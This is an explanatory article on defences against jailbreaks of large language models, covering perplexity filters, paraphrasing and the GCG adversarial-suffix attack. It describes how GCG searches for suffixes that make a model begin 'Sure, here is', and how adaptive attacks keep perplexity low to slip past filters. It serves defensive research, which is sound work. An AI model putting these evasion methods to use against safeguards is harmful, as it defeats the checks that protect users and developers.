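# Detection and mitigation defences against jailbreaks of large language models

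## The two kinds of defence, and the attack that prompted them

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies that turn these models into chatbots train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are very simple. In their survey, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recall that early on, asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to play a character without rules could be enough.

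Many defences that researchers have added on top of this training fall into two groups. Detection-based defences judge the prompt or the answer and block what they flag. Mitigation-based defences change the prompt, or the way the model generates its answer, so that any attack loses its effect. They do this without judging whether there is an attack.

In the survey's formal definition of a jailbreak, an attacker takes a harmful request $P$ that the model $M$ would refuse and transforms it into a jailbreak prompt $P_j = T(P)$. The attack succeeds if the response $M(P_j)$ fulfils the intent of $P$. A detector looks for traces of the transformation in $P_j$, or for harm in the response. A mitigation makes $T$ ineffective, ideally without anyone having to know that $T$ was applied.

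Some models resist jailbreaks much better than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. The testers jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of 14,000 dollars.

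### From the user's text to the answer

When a user asks for instructions on counterfeiting money, the chat program places the request inside a longer prompt before the model receives it, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The longer prompt starts with a system prompt from the developer, such as an instruction to be helpful and avoid harm. Markers show where the user's text begins and where the answer should start. The user controls only the request itself.

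A tokenizer then splits the whole prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads, often a word or part of one. The same letters can be split in different ways. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) give the example of "studying", which can enter the model as one token or as "study" followed by "ing". The model receives a different input in each case, though the text looks the same to a human reader.

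From the tokens the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the next token. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it, and the model runs again on the longer sequence until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_H$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of single steps:

$$p(y_{1:H} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})$$

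Each step in generating an answer depends on the ones before it, so the first few words strongly affect the rest. Refusals and compliant answers usually diverge in these words, with a refusal starting with "Sorry" and a compliant answer with "Sure".

A defence can act at several points on this path. It can inspect or rewrite the user's text before it reaches the tokenizer, change how the tokenizer splits it, or add something to the system prompt. During generation, it can monitor the model's internal activity or shift the probabilities from which the decoding rule picks. It can also check the finished answer before the user sees it. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise sorts defences into those that act before, during and after the model's processing. Developers can also retrain the model, which permanently changes the middle of the path and falls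 outside this scheme.

### Detection and mitigation

Dividing defences into detection and mitigation is more useful for understanding how they affect users than sorting them by their position in the system. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used this division to organise the defences of the time. It gave examples of each class but no formal definition.

They classed perplexity filters and self-examination as detection. A perplexity filter blocks a prompt if a language model assigns the text too low a probability. In self-examination, the model is given its own answer and asked whether that answer is harmful. They also classed the keyword and content filters of Bing Chat and Bard, two commercial chatbots of 2023, as detection. In their experiments, anything a detector flagged produced the same one-sentence apology.

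The SafeDecoding paper classes several defences, including its own, as mitigation. In paraphrasing, a second model restates the prompt before the protected model reads it. Retokenization splits the same text into different and usually smaller tokens. Other mitigation defences add safety reminders to the system prompt or place worked examples of refusals before the user's request. SafeDecoding itself raises the probability of a refusal during the first two tokens of the answer, then lets the model continue as normal.

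| Where the defence acts | Detection | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| The user's text | Perplexity filter, keyword filter, guard model (a separate model trained to classify prompts or answers as harmful or harmless) | Paraphrasing |
| The split into tokens | | Retokenization |
| The surrounding prompt | | Safety reminder, examples of refusals |
| Generation | Checks on the model's internal states | SafeDecoding |
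| The finished answer | Self-examination, guard model | |

The division has held up reasonably well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, though they disagree with the 2024 paper about at least one defence, SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and then combines the results. Xu, Jiang and colleagues class it as detection, Zhao and colleagues class it as mitigation, and the 2026 survey groups it with the checks on finished answers. Each classification is reasonable, because the method both alters the prompt and draws a conclusion from the results. The meaning of "mitigation" also varies. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, it refers only to dealing with a harmful answer after the model has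 produced it.

Detection and mitigation fail in different ways. When a detector wrongly flags a harmless prompt, only the user who sent it is affected. A mitigation defence such as a paraphraser has no threshold to set wrongly, but it rewrites every prompt, so every user gets an answer to a slightly different question from the one they asked. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which mitigation refuses less often but tends to lower the quality of answers, while detection leaves answers unchanged but refuses too much.

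How much each kind of defence interferes with ordinary use has to be measured, and detection can interfere more than mitigation. Jain and colleagues found that their perplexity filter flagged about one harmless prompt in ten, which they judged too many for a filter that discards everything it flags. Xu and colleagues tested the chat model Llama 2 on MT-Bench, which scores instruction following from 1 to 10. The model's score fell from 6.38 to 5.52 with paraphrasing and to 1.31 with self-examination, apparently because the self-examination check repeatedly mistook harmless answers for harmful ones.

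A detector gives the operator a list of suspicious prompts and the accounts behind them, which a rewriting step cannot do. The two kinds of defence can also be combined. Jain and colleagues thought paraphrasing was most realistic when applied only to prompts that a detector had already flagged. A false alarm then leads to a reworded prompt instead of a refusal.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Much of this defensive work began as a response to one attack. Until mid-2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, which took effort, and providers could often patch them. Some researchers had reported that they could not get reliable attacks from automatic search. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published an automatic method that produced reliable attacks. It leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a string after it, called an adversarial suffix. A search procedure called greedy coordinate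 gradient (GCG) chooses the suffix to stop the model from refusing.

In their search, Zou and colleagues scored each suffix by how probable it made an answer that begins by agreeing and repeating the request, along the lines of "Sure, here is". They found that a model that starts this way tends to go on to give the harmful answer. They targeted the opening rather than a full answer because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix fitted to one of them would work for only that request. The target includes the repetition because a suffix could make the word "Sure" likely just by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke, which would not help the attacker.

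Finding a good suffix is hard because tokens are discrete. An attacker who works on an image can adjust its pixels in tiny steps along the gradient, the direction in which a small change most improves the score. Tokens have no intermediate values, so an attacker can't adjust a suffix in tiny steps. Trying every suffix is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives roughly $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes.

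For each position in the suffix, GCG uses the gradient to estimate roughly which replacement tokens would improve the score, and shortlists the most promising. It then draws a batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the true score, keeps the best one and repeats the process. An older method, AutoPrompt, was almost identical but chose one position in advance and considered swaps only there. This small difference had a surprisingly large effect in tests on the open chat model Vicuna, where AutoPrompt got the model to output an exact target string in 25% of cases and GCG in 88%.

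The search can also score a suffix on several requests and models at once, which favours suffixes that work across many of them. Such suffixes made Vicuna produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. They also worked on commercial models whose internals the attackers had never seen, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

This search produces one particular sequence of tokens, and it measures the effect of those tokens in that order. It hasn't measured the effect of a version that is reworded or split into different tokens, which is why rewriting the prompt tends to stop the suffix from working. Optimising over many requests makes the suffix robust to changes in the text before it, but not to changes in the suffix itself.

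The search almost always ends in a gibberish string of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code, because the score doesn't reward meaning and hardly any sequences of 20 tokens are sentences. This helps defenders, since gibberish is easy to spot.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues, who tested a range of simple defences against GCG in September 2023, searched for a 20-token suffix over 500 steps against two open models together, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. This took 513,000 evaluations across the two models. They estimated that the attack needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier, and noted that crafting a single string can take hours even on several graphics processors. An attacker who finds a universal suffix can reuse it on many requests without repeating the search, unless a defence forces a new one.

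### Fluent attacks

Fluent attacks are jailbreaks written in ordinary, readable language, and they work through their content or framing. Some wrap the request in a story inside a story. Some use persuasion techniques from social science, or disguise the request as a harmless task such as completing code. Others spread it over a conversation in which no single message looks alarming. People write some of these attacks by hand, but others are automated. In PAIR, a method from 2023, a second language model drafts a jailbreak and revises it based on the target's response.

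Unlike an adversarial suffix, a persuasive prompt reads like ordinary text, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. Paraphrasing is also a weak defence, because a faithful paraphrase preserves meaning and this attack works through its meaning. A paraphraser good enough to leave honest users' requests intact will tend to leave a persuasive frame intact as well.

Fluent attacks make up most of the literature. In the 2026 survey's table of 34 jailbreak methods, 23 build the prompt as whole text, eight work on individual tokens and three do both. Nearly all of the whole-text methods require only that the attacker can send prompts and read answers. They usually take less computation, although the amount varies widely. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR used about 74,000 tokens on average. LLM-Adaptive, which combines a prompt template with a search guided by the model's output probabilities, used about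 444,000. A fixed template that disguises the request as code needed fewer than 900.

Newer models have also become better at resisting attacks that search for a working prompt than attacks that reframe the request. In their survey, Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. LLM-Adaptive, a search attack, succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo, 5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never against o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in an innocent-looking task, succeeded 79.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% against o1-mini. DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, two Chinese models with openly available weights, are large exceptions to this pattern. LLM-Adaptive succeeded against them 99% and 95% of the time, respectively.

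Some jailbreaks do not fit neatly into the division between suffixes and fluent text. AutoDAN, another attack from 2023, uses a search procedure to optimise its prompts but keeps them readable. Other jailbreaks are neither fluent nor found by search, such as requests written in cipher or with a forbidden word drawn in keyboard characters. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) puts methods that conceal intent through such transformations in a separate class, called implicit attacks.

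### What the tests count

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a compliant answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that get a compliant answer}}{\text{harmful requests tried}}$$

Early papers used crude tests to decide whether a model had complied with a request. Jain and colleagues used a list of phrases from Zou and colleagues and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of them. The list includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal", and also "Hello!" and "OpenAI". This rule counts a rambling answer that never addresses the request as a successful attack, and a harmful answer as a failed one if it mentions in passing that counterfeiting is illegal.

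Xu, Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, in which GPT-4 rates the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. The two measures can disagree. Against an undefended Vicuna, both GCG and DeepInception, an attack built on nested fiction, had a 100% success rate by the phrase list, but the average harm score was 4.7 for GCG and 3.62 for DeepInception.

An attack success rate means little without the no-attack rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers without an attack. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the GCG suffix raised Vicuna's rate from 5% to 79% and Guanaco's from 31% to 96%. Alpaca, a model with hardly any safety training, went from 95% to 96%, so the suffix made almost no difference to its compliance. Falcon-7B-Instruct complied slightly less often with the suffix (70%) than without it (78%).

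The no-attack rate also sets a natural floor for a mitigation. Some papers report a defence success rate, the relative fall in attack success:

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{undefended}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{defended}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}}$$

A defence that only removed the entire suffix from Guanaco's prompts would cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 31%, the rate for plain requests. Its defence success rate would be about 68%, with the missing third due to Guanaco answering some harmful requests even without the suffix. A system that refused every request would score 100%.

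Researchers therefore also need to measure harm to ordinary users. For a detector, they measure false positives, which are harmless prompts or answers that it flags. A mitigation does not flag anything, so researchers compare the quality of answers to harmless prompts with and without it, usually on a general benchmark such as MT-Bench or AlpacaEval.

### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes three levels in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and can at most send inputs and read outputs. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between and may, for example, know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

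An attacker's access to a chatbot's model is separate from their knowledge of its defence. GCG needs white-box access to some model because it computes gradients, but an attacker can run the search on an open model and try the resulting suffix on a closed one. That attacker may know nothing about the filter in front of the closed model. An adaptive attack targets a particular defence, for example by searching for a suffix that both works and has low perplexity. Many defences that do very well against other attacks do much worse against adaptive ones.

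Researchers disagree about which level of attacker access a defence should withstand. Security researchers traditionally demand white-box robustness, on the principle that secrets leak. Jain and colleagues argued that for language models this is only an aspiration, and that the realistic test is gray-box, with the parameters of the model and the filter kept secret. One of their reasons is that anyone with an open model's weights can fine-tune its refusals away and doesn't need a jailbreak. They also point out that working systems such as Apple's Face ID draw much of their security from secret parameters. The argument seems right for a hosted chatbot, but it is weaker for a company that builds its filter from publicly available parts, since an attacker can download those parts and practise on them.

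### The precedent of image classifiers

The history of adversarial attacks on images gave reason in 2023 to expect both detection and mitigation to fail. In 2013 two groups independently showed that gradients make it easy to find small changes to an input that make a classifier mislabel it. In images, these changes can be too small for a person to see. Researchers proposed defences over the following decade, and NIST describes a pattern in which they published defences tested against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then broke those defences.

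In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images, and keeping the detectors' parameters secret did not prevent this. Later theoretical work by Florian Tramèr implied that building a strong detector should be about as hard as building a classifier that resists the attack.

The image counterpart of paraphrasing did little better. It uses a generative model to encode and decode the picture, which is meant to remove the perturbation before classification. These defences often looked strong because the attacker's optimiser got stuck, and attackers broke them by modifying the optimisation. Jain and colleagues knew of one such defence, from 2022, that nobody had yet broken, but analysts suspected that attacking it merely took a lot of computation.

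Adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to ignore them, held up best in vision. It transfers poorly to language models because each training example would need its own compute-intensive search. Jain and colleagues tried to avoid that search by mixing harmful prompts written by people into the fine-tuning data, but GCG still succeeded 95% or 96% of the time. Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about the whole line of work, noting that even the best defences for images see almost no practical use because they are slow, make the classifier perform worse and stop only a narrow class of attacks.

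There were reasons to think that defences might fare differently for text than for images. An adversarial image has to look like the original, but no person checks what goes into a chatbot, so GCG's suffixes are undisguised and stand out. Text is also discrete and slow to search, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a suffix that both jailbreaks the model and meets a second condition, such as low perplexity. Jain and colleagues reported that filtering and preprocessing worked far better than the vision literature had led them to expect. They attributed this to the weakness of the text optimisers of 2023 and would not predict whether it would last.

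In the image literature, defences trained against tiny pixel changes did not stop attacks that altered the picture's content in other ways. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is an attacker who writes a persuasive paragraph instead of a suffix, which requires neither gradients nor half a million model evaluations.

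## The perplexity filter: blocking text that looks unnatural

Nobody would type a GCG suffix by hand, so a simple way to catch one is to measure how unnatural a prompt is and block anything above a limit. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model can score an existing text by reading through it and noting the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

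$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low because most words follow fairly predictably from the ones before them. In a GCG suffix almost nothing follows from anything.

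The basic filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt and blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. The scoring model can be the chatbot itself or a smaller separate model.

### How a long request hides a suffix

Suppose a harmful request is 80 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.1, so that the request alone has a perplexity of 10. The attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. The suffix alone would score 2,000, but the filter averages over all 100 tokens:

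$$\exp\left(\frac{80\ln 10 + 20\ln 2000}{100}\right) = 10^{0.8} \times 2000^{0.2} \approx 29$$

Many harmless prompts score higher than 29. The score also depends heavily on the length of the request. The same suffix gives a perplexity of about 141 after a 20-token request and about 17 after a 180-token one.

A windowed filter avoids this dilution. It splits the prompt into consecutive chunks of, say, ten tokens, computes the perplexity of each chunk and flags the prompt if any chunk exceeds the threshold. The 20-token suffix completely fills at least one chunk wherever it begins, and that chunk scores 2,000 no matter how long the request is.

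The window length is a compromise. In a very short window, a single rare name or typing error can push the score over the threshold. In a very long window, ordinary text again dilutes the suffix's score. Dilution also occurs when the suffix is shorter than the window. For example, five gibberish tokens that share a ten-token window with five ordinary ones score only 141.

### Results against GCG

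Jain and colleagues tested both versions on five open chat models with six or seven billion parameters. Each model scored prompts with its own probabilities. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The windowed filter used ten-token chunks, and its threshold was the highest score of any chunk in the same collection.

Under this rule every plain AdvBench request passes the filter, leaving the model to refuse it. The filter only has to catch the perplexity that the suffix adds. The plain filter let through 1% of GCG prompts on ChatGLM, and every other pass rate, for either the plain or the windowed filter, rounded to 0%. This matters most for Vicuna and Guanaco, which the attack usually jailbroke when there was no filter. Unfiltered suffixes succeeded only 4% of the time on ChatGLM and 12% on MPT-Chat.

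To measure false positives, Jain and colleagues ran the filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval. The plain filter flagged about 6% of them and the windowed filter about 9%, with large differences between models.

| Scoring model | Harmless prompts flagged, plain filter | Harmless prompts flagged, windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
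| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

With the same instructions and the same rule for setting the threshold, the windowed filter flagged more than six times as many harmless prompts with Guanaco as with ChatGLM. An operator therefore can't assume that a false positive rate measured on one model will hold for another. The rule probably contributes to the false positives, because AdvBench consists of short English instructions in a uniform style. Even its most unusual entry is fairly ordinary, and real users send a wider variety of text.

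### Prompt length as a second signal

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) proposed a different way to reduce false positives in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, to score 1,407 prompts they had generated with the GCG code. They compared these with about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven datasets, which included conversations, programming tasks and questions about encyclopedia passages.

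Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All scored above 200, except those in which the search had not yet replaced its placeholder suffix. However, some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and they tended to contain foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols. A short prompt gives the model little context for predicting the next word, and a single odd word largely determines the average. For some one-word messages, such as "Yes" or "Continue", perplexity could not be calculated because there was no earlier token from which to predict.

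A GCG prompt is never that short, because it contains a full request as well as a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens, using LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. Such a classifier can learn that a perplexity of 2,000 is normal in a three-word message but suspicious in a 60-token prompt.

The classifier had an F2 score of 94.2%, against 87.2% for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000 and 83.3% for a threshold of 400. The F2 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to catching attacks. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text.

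Judging from the scores, the threshold of 400 produced around 260 false alarms among some 26,000 harmless test prompts, while the classifier produced no more than two or three. The threshold's false positive rate was only about 1%, but 260 false alarms is a lot compared with 359 attacks. Attacks are presumably far rarer in a chatbot's real traffic, so nearly everything such a filter flagged there would be harmless.

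The test was also easy because most test prompts had close relatives in the training data, with similar length and perplexity. All the GCG prompts came from the same 67 requests, with about 20 suffixes for each, and the researchers divided them into training and test sets afterwards. The result shows that the two signals separate this kind of GCG prompt from ordinary text. It is weaker evidence that they would detect a suffix attached to a request of several hundred tokens, where the dilution in the worked example would be severe.

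### Setting the threshold for real traffic

Later tests show that a perplexity filter can perform badly when its threshold comes from the wrong kind of text. *ChannelGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for systems in which several models pass messages to one another, and its comparisons include a perplexity filter with a threshold based on encyclopedic text. In the tests with GPT-5, the filter blocked every attack, but it also blocked all 30 harmless questions because they were less predictable than encyclopedia prose. The attack success rate alone would have made the defence look perfect. With open models, the same filter blocked 40% of harmless questions and let through 70% of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read.

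Google's researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to protect its Gemini models from instructions hidden in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity without being attacks. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text. Its main practical attraction, which the paper also points out, is that it need not add any computation, because the model already calculates the necessary probabilities as it processes the text.

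The operator therefore has to set the threshold using a sample of the traffic the filter will receive. This is harder for a general chatbot than for, say, a customer service assistant, because users of a general chatbot paste in source code, tables, error messages and text in dozens of languages. If the operator raises the threshold enough to admit all of that, an attacker can also use less natural text without being blocked.

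### Attackers who also aim for low perplexity

Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on their filter by adding perplexity, with an adjustable weight, to the score that GCG optimizes. As they increased the weight, the suffixes became more natural but eventually stopped working. At the largest weight where the attack still had a useful effect, nearly all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher weights, the attack did no better than the harmful request with no suffix.

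Shorter suffixes gave the attacker some advantage, as expected when perplexity is averaged over a window. Suffixes of the most successful length passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, but a prompt that passes must still jailbreak the model.

The attack weakened because making the jailbreak effective and keeping the text natural usually require different tokens. GCG improves a suffix by swapping one token at a time. In readable text each word has to fit its neighbours, so a swap that strengthens the jailbreak usually makes the sentence less natural, and repairing the sentence tends to undo the jailbreak. Turning one readable sentence into another often requires several changes at once, and the versions in between score badly.

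A perplexity limit of 100 rules out all but a minute fraction of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes. The probabilities of all 20-token strings add up to one, and a string that meets the limit has a probability of at least $100^{-20}$, or $10^{-40}$, so at most $10^{40}$ strings can meet it. This explains why a search that mostly tries gibberish has trouble. But $10^{40}$ is still an enormous number, and the calculation doesn't rule out that some of those strings are effective jailbreaks, which a better search might find.

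Later work did find them. Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured perplexity with a much simpler model, which counts how often short sequences of tokens occur in a very large collection of text. When the sequences are pairs, the probability of a token depends only on the token just before it:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{number of times } x_{i-1} \text{ and } x_i \text{ occur together in that order}}{\text{number of times } x_{i-1} \text{ occurs}}$$

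If "ice" occurs 1,000 times in the collection and "cream" follows it 300 times, "cream" has a probability of 0.3 after "ice". In practice, such models adjust the counts slightly so a pair missing from the collection gets a very low probability instead of zero. Boreiko and colleagues built their model from a trillion tokens. Its scores do not depend on which chatbot is under attack, and a person can look up which pairs made a prompt look strange.

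The researchers used this measure to compare attacks under the same limit on unnaturalness. Search attacks that ignored the limit fell to a success rate near zero, much as GCG had in 2023. Search attacks adapted to stay within the limit kept most of their effectiveness. They also outperformed attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. The effective prompts relied on rare pairs of tokens, including some typical of computer code or Reddit posts. Such pairs occur in real text often enough that a filter can't simply forbid them.

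This undermines the more hopeful reading of the 2023 result. The attacker's difficulty came largely from the search method, as Jain and colleagues had suspected it might. A filter based on token pairs is easier to satisfy than one based on a full language model, because a passage can look ordinary pair by pair and still make no sense as a whole. But other search attacks, such as AutoDAN, now produce prompts that even a full language model scores as ordinary text.

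Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested perplexity filters against five kinds of search attack, including GCG and AutoDAN. They collected 1,012 attack prompts and chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. No single threshold on whole-prompt perplexity could separate the two groups. On LLaMA-2-7B, the best windowed filter reached an F1 score of 0.74. Unlike F2, F1 gives equal weight to catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. A detector that flagged every prompt in this balanced test would score 0.67, so the windowed filter added little. It would do better on ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts in this test were deliberately chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

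Their own detector uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its prediction before it reads the next token. Perplexity depends on which token then appears. An attacker can keep perplexity low by choosing only plausible tokens, but has more freedom to choose where many tokens are plausible, and entropy is high in exactly those places. The detector takes the typical entropy $\hat\mu$ and its usual variation $\hat\sigma$ from the developer's system prompt, then keeps a running total over the user's tokens:

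$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \frac{H_t - \hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\right)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$, and the total starts at zero. In ordinary text the entropy moves above and below its typical value, so the total keeps returning to zero. In a suffix the entropy tends to stay high, and the total climbs until it crosses a threshold. This detector reached an F1 score of 0.82 on LLaMA-2-7B and beat the best windowed filter on all six models in the study. About 80% of its alarms came inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters.

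### Unusual text and harmful text

An example in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows how little perplexity has to do with meaning. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045, so the extra letter raises the score far more than reversing the meaning does.

A perplexity filter therefore tests whether text is unusual. The GCG prompts of 2023 happened to be both unusual and harmful, but a harmful request in plain English is not unusual, and the filter of Jain and colleagues let such requests through by design. Fluent attacks can also go undetected. The perplexity detector in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences against such attacks, never fired in 3,000 records. A harmless pasted error message, meanwhile, can have as high a perplexity as an adversarial suffix.

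## Paraphrasing the prompt before the model reads it

A second model paraphrases every prompt, and the chatbot reads only the paraphrase. Paraphrasing will probably remove an adversarial suffix made of word fragments and stray punctuation, even if nothing has detected it. A perplexity filter, by contrast, must detect the suffix before it can act on it.

Jain and colleagues tested this idea alongside their perplexity filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They wanted a paraphraser that would restate ordinary instructions accurately but copy an adversarial suffix too inaccurately for it to work. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:" followed by the user's prompt. They capped the paraphrase at 100 tokens and set the temperature to 0.7, which made the choice of tokens partly random, so the same prompt could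 produce different paraphrases. The protected model received only the paraphrase.

One prompt in the study asked for a plan to hack into a secure network and steal information, followed by a GCG suffix. GPT-3.5 paraphrased this as a request for a strategy to breach a highly protected network and "illegally obtain confidential data", without the suffix, and the target model refused. The paraphrase is, if anything, more openly harmful than the original, because it adds the word "illegally".

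Jain and colleagues measured success rates on Vicuna and Guanaco, the two models they had used to optimise the suffixes, and on Alpaca, which answers nearly every harmful request anyway.

| Model | GCG suffix, no defence | GCG suffix, with paraphrasing | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna, paraphrasing cancelled the attack's entire effect, and no attack that had failed on the original prompt succeeded on the paraphrase. Guanaco still complied with a third of the requests after paraphrasing, but it complies with almost as many without the attack suffix. On Alpaca, paraphrasing did little to stop the attack.

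The phrase list behind these figures is a crude test of compliance, but Lin, He and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern using a trained classifier in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 40% to 1%. They also built a stronger version of GCG that favours suffixes that make the model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one, and paraphrasing cut its success rate from 75% to 5%. Without an attack, Llama 2 answered only one of 520 harmful requests.

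### Why a suffix does not survive

For a request $x$, GCG looks for a suffix $u$ that makes an agreeing opening $y^*$ as probable as possible, which means a low value of

$$L(u) = -\log p(y^* \mid x \oplus u)$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two pieces of text. With a paraphraser $R$ in between, the model reads $R(x \oplus u)$ instead. The attack now depends on a different quantity, averaged over the paraphrases that $R$ might produce:

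$$L_R(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\big(y^* \mid R(x \oplus u)\big)\right]$$

The attacker optimised the suffix for the original prompt, but the model receives a paraphrase. Because the search never computed $L_R$, a suffix that scores well on $L$ can score very poorly on $L_R$.

The suffix would still work if the paraphraser copied it. If the paraphraser copied each of 20 suffix tokens correctly with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, all 20 would survive about 12% of the time. At 50% per token, they would all survive about once in a million tries. A suffix may tolerate some damage, so this calculation probably exaggerates its fragility. But the paraphraser probably wouldn't copy the suffix anyway, because it is instructed to restate what the text means and the suffix means nothing.

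A suffix can be fitted as closely to one model as to one wording. Lin and colleagues found that none of their GCG prompts for Llama 2 7B worked on Llama 2 13B, and only 2% worked on Llama 3 8B. The universal suffixes of Zou and colleagues transferred much better, but the search that produced them did not score them on paraphrases either.

Lin and colleagues also examined what paraphrasing changes inside the model, which represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar form and found the two directions in which the prompts' representations varied most. In Llama 2, these directions mainly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Successful jailbreaks had moved further towards the harmless group than failed ones.

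They then compared the positions of prompts before and after paraphrasing. For prompts from the stronger attack that stopped working once paraphrased, the shift accounted for 54% of the variation along the two harmfulness directions, but only 12% along all other directions. Paraphrasing removed the disguise and kept most of the rest of the meaning. The few prompts that still worked barely moved along the harmfulness directions, where the shift accounted for 1% of the variation.

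The same measurement gave a different result for a strengthened version of AutoDAN, whose optimised prompts are readable. The prompts that stopped working had shifted less along the harmfulness directions (4%) than along other directions (13%). There were only about a dozen of these prompts, so the figures may mean little. The explanation that paraphrasing removes a disguise has decent support for suffixes but not much for readable prompts.

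### Attackers who expect a paraphraser

In all these tests, the researchers prepared the attacks without the paraphraser in mind. An attacker who knew about it would want to minimise $L_R$ directly, but GCG is badly suited to that.

GCG uses gradients to shortlist token swaps in its suffix. A paraphraser interrupts this calculation because it outputs discrete tokens, chosen partly at random. A tiny change to the suffix usually leaves those tokens unchanged and occasionally replaces one with another, so there is no usable gradient from the chatbot's answer back to the suffix.

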